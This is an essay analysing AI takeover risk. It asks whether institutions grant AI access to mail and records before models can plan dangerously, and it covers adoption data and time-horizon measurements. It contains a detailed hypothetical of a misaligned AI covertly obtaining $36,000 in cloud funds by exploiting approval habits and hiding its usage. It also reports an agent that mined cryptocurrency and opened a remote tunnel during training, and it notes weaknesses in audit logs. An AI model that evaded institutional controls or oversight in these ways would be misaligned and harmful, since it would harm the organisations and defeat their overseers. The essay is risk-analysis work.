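# Whether AI gains broad access to institutions before or after it can plan dangerously

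## Why the order of access and planning ability matters

A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Researchers in AI safety worry that such a system would try to gain power, in the form of money, computing hardware or control over decisions, because power helps with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out this argument at length. Institutions such as companies, banks and ministries hold most power, and much of what an outsider would need to know about them is not public. Institutions are now giving AI systems access to their mail, records and software, while developers are making the same systems better at carrying out long plans. These trends may advance at different speeds. Whether broad access or dangerous planning ability comes first may determine how much information about institutions the first dangerous AI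 planner has, and whether people learn anything from its mistakes.

### One plan, told twice

Suppose an AI system works for a company of two thousand people and has the goal of running its own jobs on the company's cloud account for a few months. It can file a purchase request through the ordinary form. In the first case, it also has a year of the company's mail and approval records to draw on.

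The written policy requires two signatures on anything above $10,000. The AI has learned from the records that the infrastructure team's renewals pass with one signature up to about $40,000 if the request includes last year's ticket number. The controller, who approves spending, asks for a usage graph only when a request comes from a new cost centre. In early August the controller is away, and a deputy clears the whole queue on Friday afternoon. One research project ended in spring, but nobody closed its cost centre. The AI files a $36,000 renewal for that project, in the usual two lines and with the right ticket number, and the deputy approves it. The jobs run at night on the machine type the project always used. The project's former lead still gets a monthly cost report and could catch this, but hasn't replied to one in a year of mail.

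Suppose instead that the AI plans equally well and can file the same form, but has read only the annual report, the website, some job advertisements, the published purchasing policy and many textbooks. It writes a better request than any employee would, with a three-page business case, and addresses it to the chief financial officer, whom the annual report names as responsible for spending. The finance chief never sees requests of this size and forwards it to the controller with a query. The controller does not recognise the cost centre, because the AI had to guess the number. The AI picked the engineer it names as sponsor from an old conference programme, but she changed teams in the winter and has never heard of the request. Even if the money came through, the jobs would start on a machine type that the company has never rented, and the cloud team would get a cost alarm overnight. The AI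 has failed to find slack in the budget, choose the right approver, make the request look normal and hide the usage. It can learn from these failures and try again, but people see each failed attempt.

Human insiders offer a rough comparison. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people used their jobs to defraud their employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and more than half of those tips came from employees. Internal audit caught 15% and management review 13%. The typical scheme ran for twelve months before it was detected. The median loss was $50,000 when the culprit had been in the job for less than a year and $200,000 when it was more than ten. This only weakly supports the idea that inside knowledge helps, because long-serving staff also tend to hold more authority, which itself raises losses, and the sample contains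 only frauds that were discovered.

AI systems have already diverted computing power, though without the informed AI's skill. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the servers used to train ROME, an AI agent, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The developers first assumed it was an ordinary security problem, such as a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. When the alerts kept recurring, they compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the model itself was making the connections, during tasks that didn't require them. It had used graphics processors for mining and, in one case, had opened a remote-access tunnel to an outside machine. The developers regard this as a side effect of training an agent by trial and reward, and nothing in their account points to a long plan.

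### The knowledge gap, access and planning

The two AIs in the budget story differ only in their knowledge gap, which is what a planner needs to know about an institution or its people but doesn't. One of them closed that gap through deployment access, meaning what a deployed AI system may read and do inside an organisation. The breadth of this access is the number of institutions that admit AI, and its depth is how much each one lets the AI read and do. An AI that can read a year of one company's mail has deep access to that company, but learns little about how the tax office approves spending. Access also tends to bring new powers to act, which are a separate danger. In the story, both AIs have the same powers, which isolates the effect of knowledge.

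Planning capability is the ability to choose and carry out many steps toward a distant goal and to adjust when steps fail. Researchers often measure it by the length of the tasks a model can finish. It counts as dangerous planning capability once it would be enough for a serious attempt to gain power against human resistance, assuming the AI also had enough knowledge, so the definition separates ability from information. Carlsmith uses a different standard. He worries about systems with "strategic awareness", meaning that they could predict about as well as a human what would happen if, for example, they had more computing power, and use that prediction in their plans. The ignorant AI in the budget story meets this standard because it has the general knowledge of what computing power is good for, even though it lacks the information about who signs for it.

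A warning shot is a visible, survivable failure or attack by an AI that changes what people believe or do about the risk. Carlsmith uses the term more loosely, for any case where people notice and correct a comparatively weak system's misaligned attempt to seize power, and considers their reaction separately.

### Two chains of premises

If broad access comes first, the argument for worry goes like this:

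1. Institutions let AI systems read their mail, records and decisions before any system has dangerous planning capability.
2. This access supplies knowledge that public text lacks, and later, stronger models take it over.
3. The first misaligned system with dangerous planning capability therefore starts out informed.
4. An informed planner fails less often, and its failures look like ordinary business.
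5. People get few warning shots, or none, before an attempt that works.

If planning capability comes first, the hopeful version goes like this:

1. A misaligned system reaches dangerous planning capability while institutions still keep AI at a distance.
2. It starts with a large knowledge gap, and plans made in ignorance tend to fail.
3. It acts anyway.
4. People see the failure and understand what it was.
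5. They respond before a better-informed system tries.

Instead of acting without inside knowledge, the planner could wait until institutions give it access. People would then face an informed planner, but they would have some extra time to prepare. The planner could also seek the knowledge itself by breaking into a mail server, corresponding with a clerk, or filing small, harmless requests to learn who answers them. Those moves can go wrong too, but copying a mailbox would probably attract less attention than a failed attempt to take control of the budget.

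The hopeful outcome requires four things: the gap matters, the planner acts, people see the failure, and people respond. If each has a 70% probability given the ones before it, all four happen about 24% of the time. These figures are illustrative, but they show why someone can think each step is likely and still not count on a warning.

### Where the chains can break

Both chains assume that the missing knowledge matters. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a design for a company-wide AI system, includes how controllers decide what to approve in its list of things that firms mostly leave unwritten. It relies on management research and does not measure what a planner loses by not knowing them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), on software assurance, makes the simpler point that context an AI tool cannot access cannot affect its results. That is hard to dispute, but some plans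 need very little context. ROME needed nobody's approval because it already had access to the processors. A capable planner might likewise bypass the controller by using a method that works the same way everywhere, such as exploiting a flaw in widely used software. The missing knowledge matters most for plans that depend on people's consent.

Access may also fail to supply the knowledge. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional financial-technology company with 250 customers and 3,506 recorded calls, and gave AI agents read-only access to its business systems. One question asked what discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract record shows zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent support ticket, up to fifteen. The tickets show that the customer was owed the full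 fifteen. The best of twelve agents answered such questions correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six underlying models never got more than 6 right. In the two hardest questions, several records looked right and nothing indicated which one the company relied on. For one of them, an agent had to work out which of several renewal offers was still valid on the day the customer signed. The twelve agents got these two questions right once in 72 total attempts, and the strongest agents searched less on them than on any of the others.

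The models were capable. When the question or a company document spelled out every rule and the agents could run code, four of the six answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. So an AI with permission to read a company's files may still not know how to interpret them, and a capable planner new to those files could trust the wrong record. The experiment is less informative about an AI that has worked somewhere for a year, because every agent was new to the company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues describe the missing facts as a handful that an employee picks up in the first weeks. They used one generated company and did not measure how well people would do.

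Other knowledge is never written down in the files. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing what AI assistants remember across an organisation, borrows a distinction between three kinds of tacit knowledge: bodily skill, knowledge that a group holds collectively, and "relational" knowledge, which one person holds through their practice and dealings with others. According to the proposal, AI memory can begin to approximate only the relational kind. That would be enough for the budget plan, because knowing which requests a controller approves with little scrutiny is relational knowledge, and a year of approvals shows which requests those are. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) also cites work by Cho and colleagues in which language models extracted useful tacit knowledge from experts' behaviour.

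An AI that can plan but knows little about the institutions it deals with may not act at all. Carlsmith expects misaligned systems to make fewer detectable mistakes as they get better at foreseeing consequences. An AI can suspect that some detail of its request is wrong without knowing which one, and that suspicion may be enough reason to wait.

If the AI does act, somebody has to recognise the failure. ROME's developers saw the alerts but at first blamed a misconfiguration or an intruder. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says people often dismiss such behaviour in AI products as "glitches". Detection is easier in the budget story than it might be elsewhere, because a strange three-page letter makes people ask who wrote it, while one odd request among thousands of automated ones might not. Carlsmith points out that detection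 can also improve, so this link could grow stronger with time.

Pessimists most doubt that people would respond well to warning signs. Carlsmith observes that noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and that penalising a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies that people detect. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra describes an imaginary company that catches its model trying to seize control and trains against the behaviour, which would probably teach the model to wait longer before trying again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a visible disaster will almost certainly come from a fairly weak AI, so developers can present smarter AI as the cure. They also describe the reaction to the warning signs so far as a collective shrug, though they wrote that in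 August 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026.

The order of events may affect the response to a warning shot regardless of what the planner knows. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo imagines weak AI systems spreading through the economy and earning so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to keep AI out of positions of power. So if access comes first, a warning shot would come when institutions already depend on the AI systems they would have to remove.

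### Before and after are matters of degree

AI's access to institutions and its ability to plan both grow gradually, so neither arrives on a single date. Carlsmith notes that strategic awareness comes in degrees, and that deployment is sometimes a long series of decisions, each giving a system somewhat more influence. A company might give an AI access to its code one year, its email the next and its approval queue the year after. A hospital or a defence ministry may adopt AI years after a software firm does, while the laboratories that build the models use them first. The same AI planner can therefore know a lot about one institution and little about another at the same time.

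Knowledge and planning ability can also substitute for each other, up to a point. A mediocre planner with the approval records might get the $36,000 that a brilliant planner without them could not. A more exact question is therefore how large the knowledge gap will be at the institutions a plan has to pass through when planning capability becomes dangerous. Even the informed AI in the budget story had studied only one of these institutions, the company. If the cloud provider has a fraud desk that investigates sudden night-time usage in dormant projects, the plan fails there, and the company's mail may not mention that desk at all.

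## How deployment gives a model knowledge, and how far it has spread

The informed AI in the budget story had learned from a year of its company's mail and approval records. Permission to open a mailbox isn't enough for a model to learn any of this. Someone has to connect an account, the AI system has to find the right documents, those documents have to fit into what the model can read at one time, and something has to store the result after the task ends. Some information is lost at every step, so an institution can give AI broad permissions while the model learns rather little.

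### From permission to knowledge

An employee or administrator usually begins by connecting an account. They sign in and approve a list of what the software may do, such as read mail, create drafts and open files. The mail service then issues the software a digital key, which works until it expires or somebody revokes it. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that keep working when nobody is giving them instructions. Each has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement. Reynar (2026) notes that a dot also reads the connected apps in the background, using read-only tools, in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, an essay on the blog of a company that sells its own workplace assistant.

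The system can read only what the account can open. A purchasing clerk's account contains the clerk's requests and the replies to them, but not the controller's private messages with the finance chief about which teams pad their budgets. No account contains unrecorded conversations. Old sharing settings can also expose files that nobody meant to share. Syskit, which sells software for governing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at US and UK organisations with 500 or more employees. Poireault reported in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (2026) that 41% of the organisations left internal file-sharing sites open to all staff, and 35% said that former employees' files were still available to active users.

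A connected system rarely reads everything it could. When it gets a task, it runs a search that returns a handful of messages or files that look relevant. Suppose the AI in the budget story searches for how to get a cloud renewal approved. The top result is probably the written purchasing policy. No document states the one-signature exception for the infrastructure team. The exception is a pattern across perhaps sixty old requests, and the AI would see it only if it pulled them all and compared the amounts with the signatures. An AI that can run code on the approval records could do this in a minute, but it would first have to think of checking. The budget plan depended on habits like this one, and search is much worse at finding them than at finding what somebody wrote down.

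An agent that reads all day can still miss much of what is new. Lorica (2026), in *The AI Agents People Use at Home Are Showing Up at Work*, cites a nine-day experiment in which four always-on agents had to watch six websites for new items. None caught much more than half of the items.

The search results go into the model's working context, which is all the text it can take into account while it works. For illustration, someone who handles 40 messages of 150 words on each of 250 working days gets through 1.5 million words a year. A model whose context holds 750,000 words could take in half of that mailbox at once, with no room left for the approval records. Many systems therefore shorten documents before the model reads them. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) explains that its new connections for agents return "synthesized summaries" instead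 of raw data, which lowers cost and delay. A summary of the August approvals would probably include that a deputy approved a $36,000 request, but might well omit that she approved the whole queue in eleven minutes on a Friday afternoon.

When the session ends, the context goes with it. The model's weights, the numbers that training fixed and that determine how it responds to any text, are the same as before. Anything that lasts has to sit somewhere else:

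- The system can write notes, or save a memory that the product loads into later sessions. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* says that a dot starts with context from the user's ChatGPT memory and learns how that person likes to work. A memory contains only what seemed worth saving at the time. An AI that files expense claims in May has no reason to note that the controller goes away in August.
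- It can build an index, which stores passages in a numerical form so that later searches can find them by meaning. An index loses little text, but the model still has to search it and read the results.
- The developer can train a later model on the material. This changes the weights, so every copy of the later model carries the result. Training tends to preserve what recurs across many documents and to blur what appears once. A model trained on thousands of companies' mail might learn that deputies clear queues quickly, and still not know the number of one company's dormant cost centre.

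### A million inboxes in separate sessions

A popular model may run in millions of sessions on the same day. These sessions share weights but not contexts, so a copy working in one company's mail has no information about what another copy is reading elsewhere. On the round numbers above, a million mailboxes hold 1.5 trillion words a year, two million times what a single session's context can hold.

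Something has to pool the material before any copy of the model can use all of it. A developer could train on it, a company could give its agents a shared memory, or agents could send each other messages. A company could also give one agent administrator access, letting it search every mailbox in the firm, but the agent would still read only what it searched for.

Whether pooling knowledge across copies of a model matters depends on the plan. The AI in the budget story needed one company's records, which it could have found in one session with the right searches. But the cloud provider's fraud desk could have defeated its plan. Even if another copy of the same model worked at the cloud provider and read the fraud desk's procedures every morning, the plan would still fail if the two copies had no way to share information.

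A model with ongoing access to an institution's systems doesn't need to remember everything, because it can look things up when it needs them. Counting only what a model has read so far therefore understates how useful its access is. However, each lookup can leave an entry in a log, which could expose a model that is trying to plan unnoticed.

### In-place upgrades

Suppose that in March a company considers an AI assistant for its finance team. The security staff find that it summarises mail well but loses track of any task longer than an hour, so they decide that letting it read the approval queue is a small risk. In November the provider makes an in-place upgrade, replacing the model with a much stronger one while the product's accounts, connections and permissions stay the same.

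The key that the mail service issued in March identifies the product and the account and lists what the software may do. Such keys don't normally specify a model, so when a new model replaces the old one, the key still works and the approval screen doesn't reappear. The new model can open the queue on the day it arrives, although the company granted that access after watching a weaker model.

Along with the connection, the new model gets the notes, memories and indexes that the old one left behind, and it works with staff who stopped checking the assistant's work in June. It doesn't get the contexts of past sessions, but it can usually reread the original documents. It may also learn more from them, because the weaker model could have read the same sixty renewals and missed the one-signature pattern. The access therefore yields more than it did before, even though its depth on paper hasn't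 changed.

Access granted to harmless systems affects whether AI gains broad access before it can plan dangerously, because a new model can take over the access of the one it replaces. If institutions had to approve access for each new model, they could assess its planning ability and refuse. With in-place upgrades, years of small decisions about weak models can leave a strong model with broad access that nobody decided to give it. This requires the model to be released, since a model that only its developer uses has no customers' accounts to take over.

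In November 2026, OpenAI added a new model, GPT-6.2, to existing products. *GPT-6.2*, a page of OpenAI's customer documentation, describes what the model brought to the Responses API (through which developers build their own software on OpenAI's models), the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT Work. Companies were already using Codex and ChatGPT Work in August, when OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* announced a new tool for their administrators. The GPT-6.2 page also covers which models are available and how to set them, and OpenAI publishes a changelog and a list of the models and features it is retiring. Developers who name an older model in every request can generally keep it until the provider retires it, while people who use a finished product more often get the provider's default model.

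Dots are a less certain example of a model swap, because they launched on GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's short description of the GPT-6.2 release does not list them among the products that received the newer model. They are a good example of a related problem, in which a new kind of agent arrives under an old approval. Lorica reports that dots reached 18% of companies within two weeks, helped by launching inside ChatGPT, which 85% of companies had already approved. Those companies had mostly approved a program that answers questions, and the same approval then gave them one that works overnight.

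The old approval may explain less of this than it seems to. Meta's agent Muse did not have ChatGPT's head start, but in the same data, which Lorica takes from the security company Jazz, it touched corporate data at 6% of companies on its launch day and at 39% within six weeks. Employees can connect these agents to their work accounts themselves. A company counts the same whether one employee connects a calendar or the whole finance team connects its mail, so the percentages measure how many companies the agents have reached but not how much access they have at each one.

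Google says that agents which look up its tools each time they run will automatically benefit as it improves how those tools retrieve context. Retrieval, which loses so much, can therefore improve without the customer changing the model, the agent or the permissions.

### What customers could review

Companies on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan had some warning about dots. During a preview that ended on 18 November 2026, administrators could switch dots on for chosen roles. From that date, companies got dots by default unless an administrator opted out, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* confirmed this on 2 December. Administrators could also use the August plugin to look at usage, manage permissions and set limits. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Enterprise Admin Checklist* (2026) separated the September changes that stayed off until an administrator acted from those that changed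 access. An attentive administrator therefore had what she needed to keep dots out.

Checking afterwards what an agent has done is harder. Lorica notes that personal agents of this kind run on the vendor's computers, out of view of the company's own security software, and that the audit log attributes their work to the employee. A controller who checked who had opened sixty old renewals would find a colleague's name. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes a partial remedy that Google announced in April 2026. A company can give each agent its own cryptographic ID, which links every action to that agent and to a set of authorisation rules. This distinguishes the agent's actions from the employee's, but it wouldn't reveal an in-place upgrade unless the company writes the model's version into the rules, because an agent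 can keep its ID when the model behind it changes.

Customers also have a decent reason to accept upgrades without a new review each time. A newer model may be harder for an attacker to trick, and a company that stays with the old model is left with that model's faults.

### How many institutions have let AI in

The largest figures for AI use count individual users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users of its own products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), draws on evidence from before December 2025 and estimates that the leading systems together have at least 700 million weekly users. In some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably still below 10%. These figures are a poor measure of AI's spread through institutions, because they count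 a student who asks for a recipe the same as a controller who connects AI to an approval queue.

The best official source on businesses' use of AI is a US Census Bureau survey, described in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. Every two weeks, the Bureau asks 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million whether they used AI in any of their functions in the past two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation by Kent Applied, a consultancy that sells AI services to health care organisations.

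Following an executive order, the Bureau then began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people formerly called this AI. The first two rounds with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change doesn't seem to have confused many respondents, though it makes small movements around October hard to interpret. An earlier change matters more for the long-term trend. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and about 12% of large companies said yes in September 2025. By February 2026, about 30% said yes to the broader question, but much of that increase comes from the wording.

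Other counts are higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports an index that the company Ramp calculates from business spending. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*.

| Source | Who collected the data, and what they sell | Who is in the sample | Result |
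|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, in Kent Applied | US Census Bureau; sells nothing relevant | US businesses with employees | 25.0% used AI in the past two weeks (1 November 2026) |
| Ramp AI Index, in FRED Blog | Ramp; company cards and spending software | Businesses that use Ramp | More than half paid for AI (September 2026) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Researchers at central banks and universities; nothing relevant | Nearly 6,000 executives at US, UK, German and Australian firms | 69% of firms use AI (early 2026) |
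| Syskit, in Poireault | Syskit; Microsoft 365 governance software | 327 IT and security decision-makers at US and UK organisations with 500 or more staff | 76% have deployed or piloted AI tools on Microsoft 365 data (September 2026) |

Differences in which businesses were sampled probably explain most of the spread. The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm the same as an insurer, and most firms are small. Among businesses with 250 or more employees, Willison's average of six survey rounds is 40.7%, against 21% to 23% for those with fewer than 20. Businesses that manage their spending through a young software company such as Ramp may also adopt new tools sooner. Syskit asked only large organisations and counted pilots. AI has probably entered about a quarter of US businesses, and between two-fifths and three-quarters of the large ones. Large firms hold most of the money and make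 more of the decisions that a power-seeking planner would care about, so the higher range is the relevant one here.

### How far in the AI has got

Breadth figures count a firm that pays for one chatbot subscription the same as a firm that has connected its whole mail system. The evidence on depth is thinner. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives use AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. That looks like shallow use, but hours are a poor measure of how much a model can read. An agent that goes through connected apps in the background can read a year of mail even if its owner spends only ten minutes a week talking to it. The survey also came out in February 2026, seven months before dots did.

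Syskit's survey comes closer to measuring depth. Only 43% of respondents had completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing before they deployed AI tools on their Microsoft 365 data. Only 22% had a formal policy on what agents may access, and 9% had let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it, which gives the agent very deep access if that person is an administrator. Yet 91% were confident that they could see which agents were active and what those agents could reach. That confidence may be misplaced, because 83% also claimed to know exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could have given an auditor a complete report within an hour.

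Syskit sells a remedy for this problem, so it has an interest in reporting bad results. But respondents were describing their own diligence, which people seldom understate, so the 43% figure may slightly overstate how diligent they are.

Google's controls of 24 November 2026 affect both the depth of access and how long the knowledge lasts. Google opened ready-made connections for AI agents to Gmail, Drive, Calendar, Chat and the other main parts of Workspace, its office software, so developers no longer have to write their own integration code. The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to other programs, and come with user confirmations, audit logs and controls for administrators. Their potential reach is very large. *Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) puts Workspace at 4 billion users and 13 million organisations,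 though these figures don't measure how many agents have been connected.

According to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), the new terms also require any tool that an AI agent drives to use these connections from 1 February 2027, and they forbid disguising an agent as ordinary software. At launch, the public Gmail connection let an agent search mail, read threads, apply labels and write drafts, but Google reserved sending, replying and forwarding for approved partners. Anthropic already advertises those functions in its connector for Claude. If that difference lasts, the agents of a few large AI companies will have the deepest access, and those companies also build the models with the strongest planning ability.

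The data rules bear most directly on the knowledge gap:

- A tool may process Workspace data only for active tasks that a user has authorised, and must delete it when the user disconnects.
- Nobody may use the data to train, fine-tune or evaluate a model, or to build a competing product.
- Google may limit to 30 days how long a tool keeps indexes, memories, user profiles and maps of an organisation that it has built from the data.

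A stored profile of one controller's approval habits seems to fall under the 30-day limit, so an agent that had spent a year working out those habits would have to delete the profile and rebuild it each month. But the old approvals are still in the mailbox, and as long as the connection lasts, a strong model might need only an afternoon to rebuild the profile. The limit therefore hinders a weak model more than a strong one. The training ban does more to prevent pooling, because it blocks the only route by which many companies' mail could end up in every copy of a model.

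It is unclear how strictly Google will apply these controls, since developers themselves declare whether their software is an agent. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports a backlash from business customers and developers, who said the controls could make it harder to build agents that use business data.

### Fast and slow sectors

Software companies lead in AI adoption in almost all the available data. In the Ramp data, the information sector, which includes software and publishing, has had the highest adoption since 2023, with finance and insurance close behind. Manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants follow in that order. According to the FRED Blog, a company's industry matters much more than its size.

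The official survey only partly supports health care's reputation for being slow. In early October 2026, 27.6% of US health care and social assistance businesses had used AI in the past two weeks, 3 points above the average for all businesses. That lead has been shrinking, and under the survey's new wording it was 0.3 points by 1 November. Ramp's lower ranking is compatible with this, because its index misses free tools and AI features inside other software, and a small medical practice may use nothing else. Within the sector, nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

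Health care and other high-stakes sectors may well lag in how deeply they use AI. A clinic that drafts letters with AI and a hospital that lets an agent work in patient records both count as adopters, but the hospital's use requires much more trust. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current techniques can reduce AI failures, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require, and that agents' basic errors limit their use. Their evidence is a year old, and agents have improved a good deal since. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August after a year in which deployment rose sharply, still lists doubts about agents' reliability, security and trustworthiness as a barrier to adoption. Vendors are trying to lower that barrier. OpenAI already offers dots to health care customers and points them to a list of the functions they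 may use under HIPAA, the US law on patient privacy.

Adoption in government and critical infrastructure is harder to measure. The Census survey covers businesses, and neither it nor Ramp's index includes ministries or tax offices. Power grids and benefits offices face the same demands for reliability, so a lag is likely, but these surveys don't show how long it is. Official adoption figures could also understate access, because staff sometimes use AI tools that their employer hasn't approved, a practice known as shadow AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) treats this practice as a threat to the security of critical infrastructure.

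A planner that inherited today's accounts would therefore have a small knowledge gap at many software firms, a somewhat larger one at banks and insurers, and probably a large one at a grid operator or a defence ministry. Even at institutions that keep agents out of their systems, the gap may be smaller than their rules suggest. A hospital with such a rule still writes to its software supplier about faults, password resets and which manager has to approve an update. An agent may be able to read those messages in the supplier's mailbox, since the software sector has given AI the most access.

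## How planning ability is measured and where it stands

A model that inherits an assistant's accounts can do little with them unless it can plan. In his 2021 report, Carlsmith worries about systems that combine three properties. *Advanced capability* means that a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, persuasion, scientific research or political strategy. *Agentic planning* means that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. *Strategic awareness* means that it understands what more power would make possible. A system can have one property without the others. Chess programs, for example, plan better than any human at chess, but they have no representation of money or computing hardware.

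Task length, the usual measure of planning capability, leaves out much of what makes a dangerous plan hard. An engineer who moves a large program to a new database may need two weeks, but automatic tests show within minutes whether each piece works, and the work depends little on how other people react. In the budget story, the AI has to predict how one deputy will read two lines of text on a Friday afternoon. Suppose it then hears nothing for ten days. The deputy may have forgotten the request, or the controller may have come back early and started asking questions. A polite reminder would help in the first case but do damage if the controller is already suspicious. A serious attempt to gain power would include many steps like this one, where success depends on how other people respond and the results come late and are hard to interpret.

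### From human working time to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, a measure that many forecasts now rely on. The work was done at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. The calculation ignores how long the model itself takes.

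Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR did this with the 228 tasks it used from January 2026:

1. METR writes the tasks, which are software jobs such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the answer.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four times in all. METR averages the successful times, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. For 29% of the tasks there were too few valid times, and METR used an expert's figure instead.
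3. The model attempts each task several times on its own, and the program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the length of the task. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR (2026) gives the formula in a March note on its modelling choices. Slightly rearranged, the predicted success rate *p* on a task of length *t* is

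*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length *t* at which the probability of success *p* is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. The odds of success (passes divided by failures) are (*h*/*t*)^β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds by the same factor, 2^β.

Suppose a model passes 89% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 80% at one-hour tasks and 67% at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are about 8 to 1, 4 to 1 and 2 to 1, so they halve each time the tasks become four times as long, which corresponds to a β of 0.5. Extending the curve gives even odds at 16 hours, which is the model's time horizon. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only one hour. The 16-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest tasks in the example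 take four hours.

Real curves can be about this shallow. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Which number matters depends on the use. A mathematician can work with a model that succeeds half the time, because a proof checker catches the failures and the model can try again. A covert plan of ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds only 11% of the time, and any failed step may alert somebody.

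### Up to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Recent growth looks faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision, found a doubling time of 131 days, or a little over four months, for models since 2023. It also estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model at the time, at 5 hours and 20 minutes.

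That month Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed roughly 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached 12 hours. By March, Cotra was calling her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

In its next update, published on 20 November 2026, METR tested public models for skills that could speed up AI research, adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly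 every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is three doublings above the January figure for Opus 4.5, though the change of tasks makes that comparison rough. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, covers only some public models, so it may miss stronger models that developers keep for internal use.

### Judgment without a quick check

The November update also tested judgment, using tasks that bear on whether AI could automate AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

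Both tasks come closer to dangerous planning than most software jobs do. Whoever designs an evaluation has to foresee how people will use it and what could make its results misleading, and no program can immediately confirm that the idea is sound. A model that is poor at telling strong arguments from weak ones may also be poor at judging a plan before acting on it. But neither task involves predicting how a controller or a minister will react. METR's researchers also know more about evaluations than almost anyone, so they may have applied a very high standard. The result counts strongly against the model only if they would have found a competent newcomer's proposals more useful.

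The way developers train models helps explain the weakness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check each answer. It is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress has accelerated mainly on programming and mathematics benchmarks, and cautions that progress in other skills may not have sped up as much. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed METR's open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

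A finance office's reply to a purchase request has drawbacks as a training signal because it takes days, comes only once, and may omit the real reason for a refusal. Developers might train models on simulated colleagues instead, but those models would learn how the simulation behaves, which may differ from how real colleagues behave.

### Benchmarks against ordinary work

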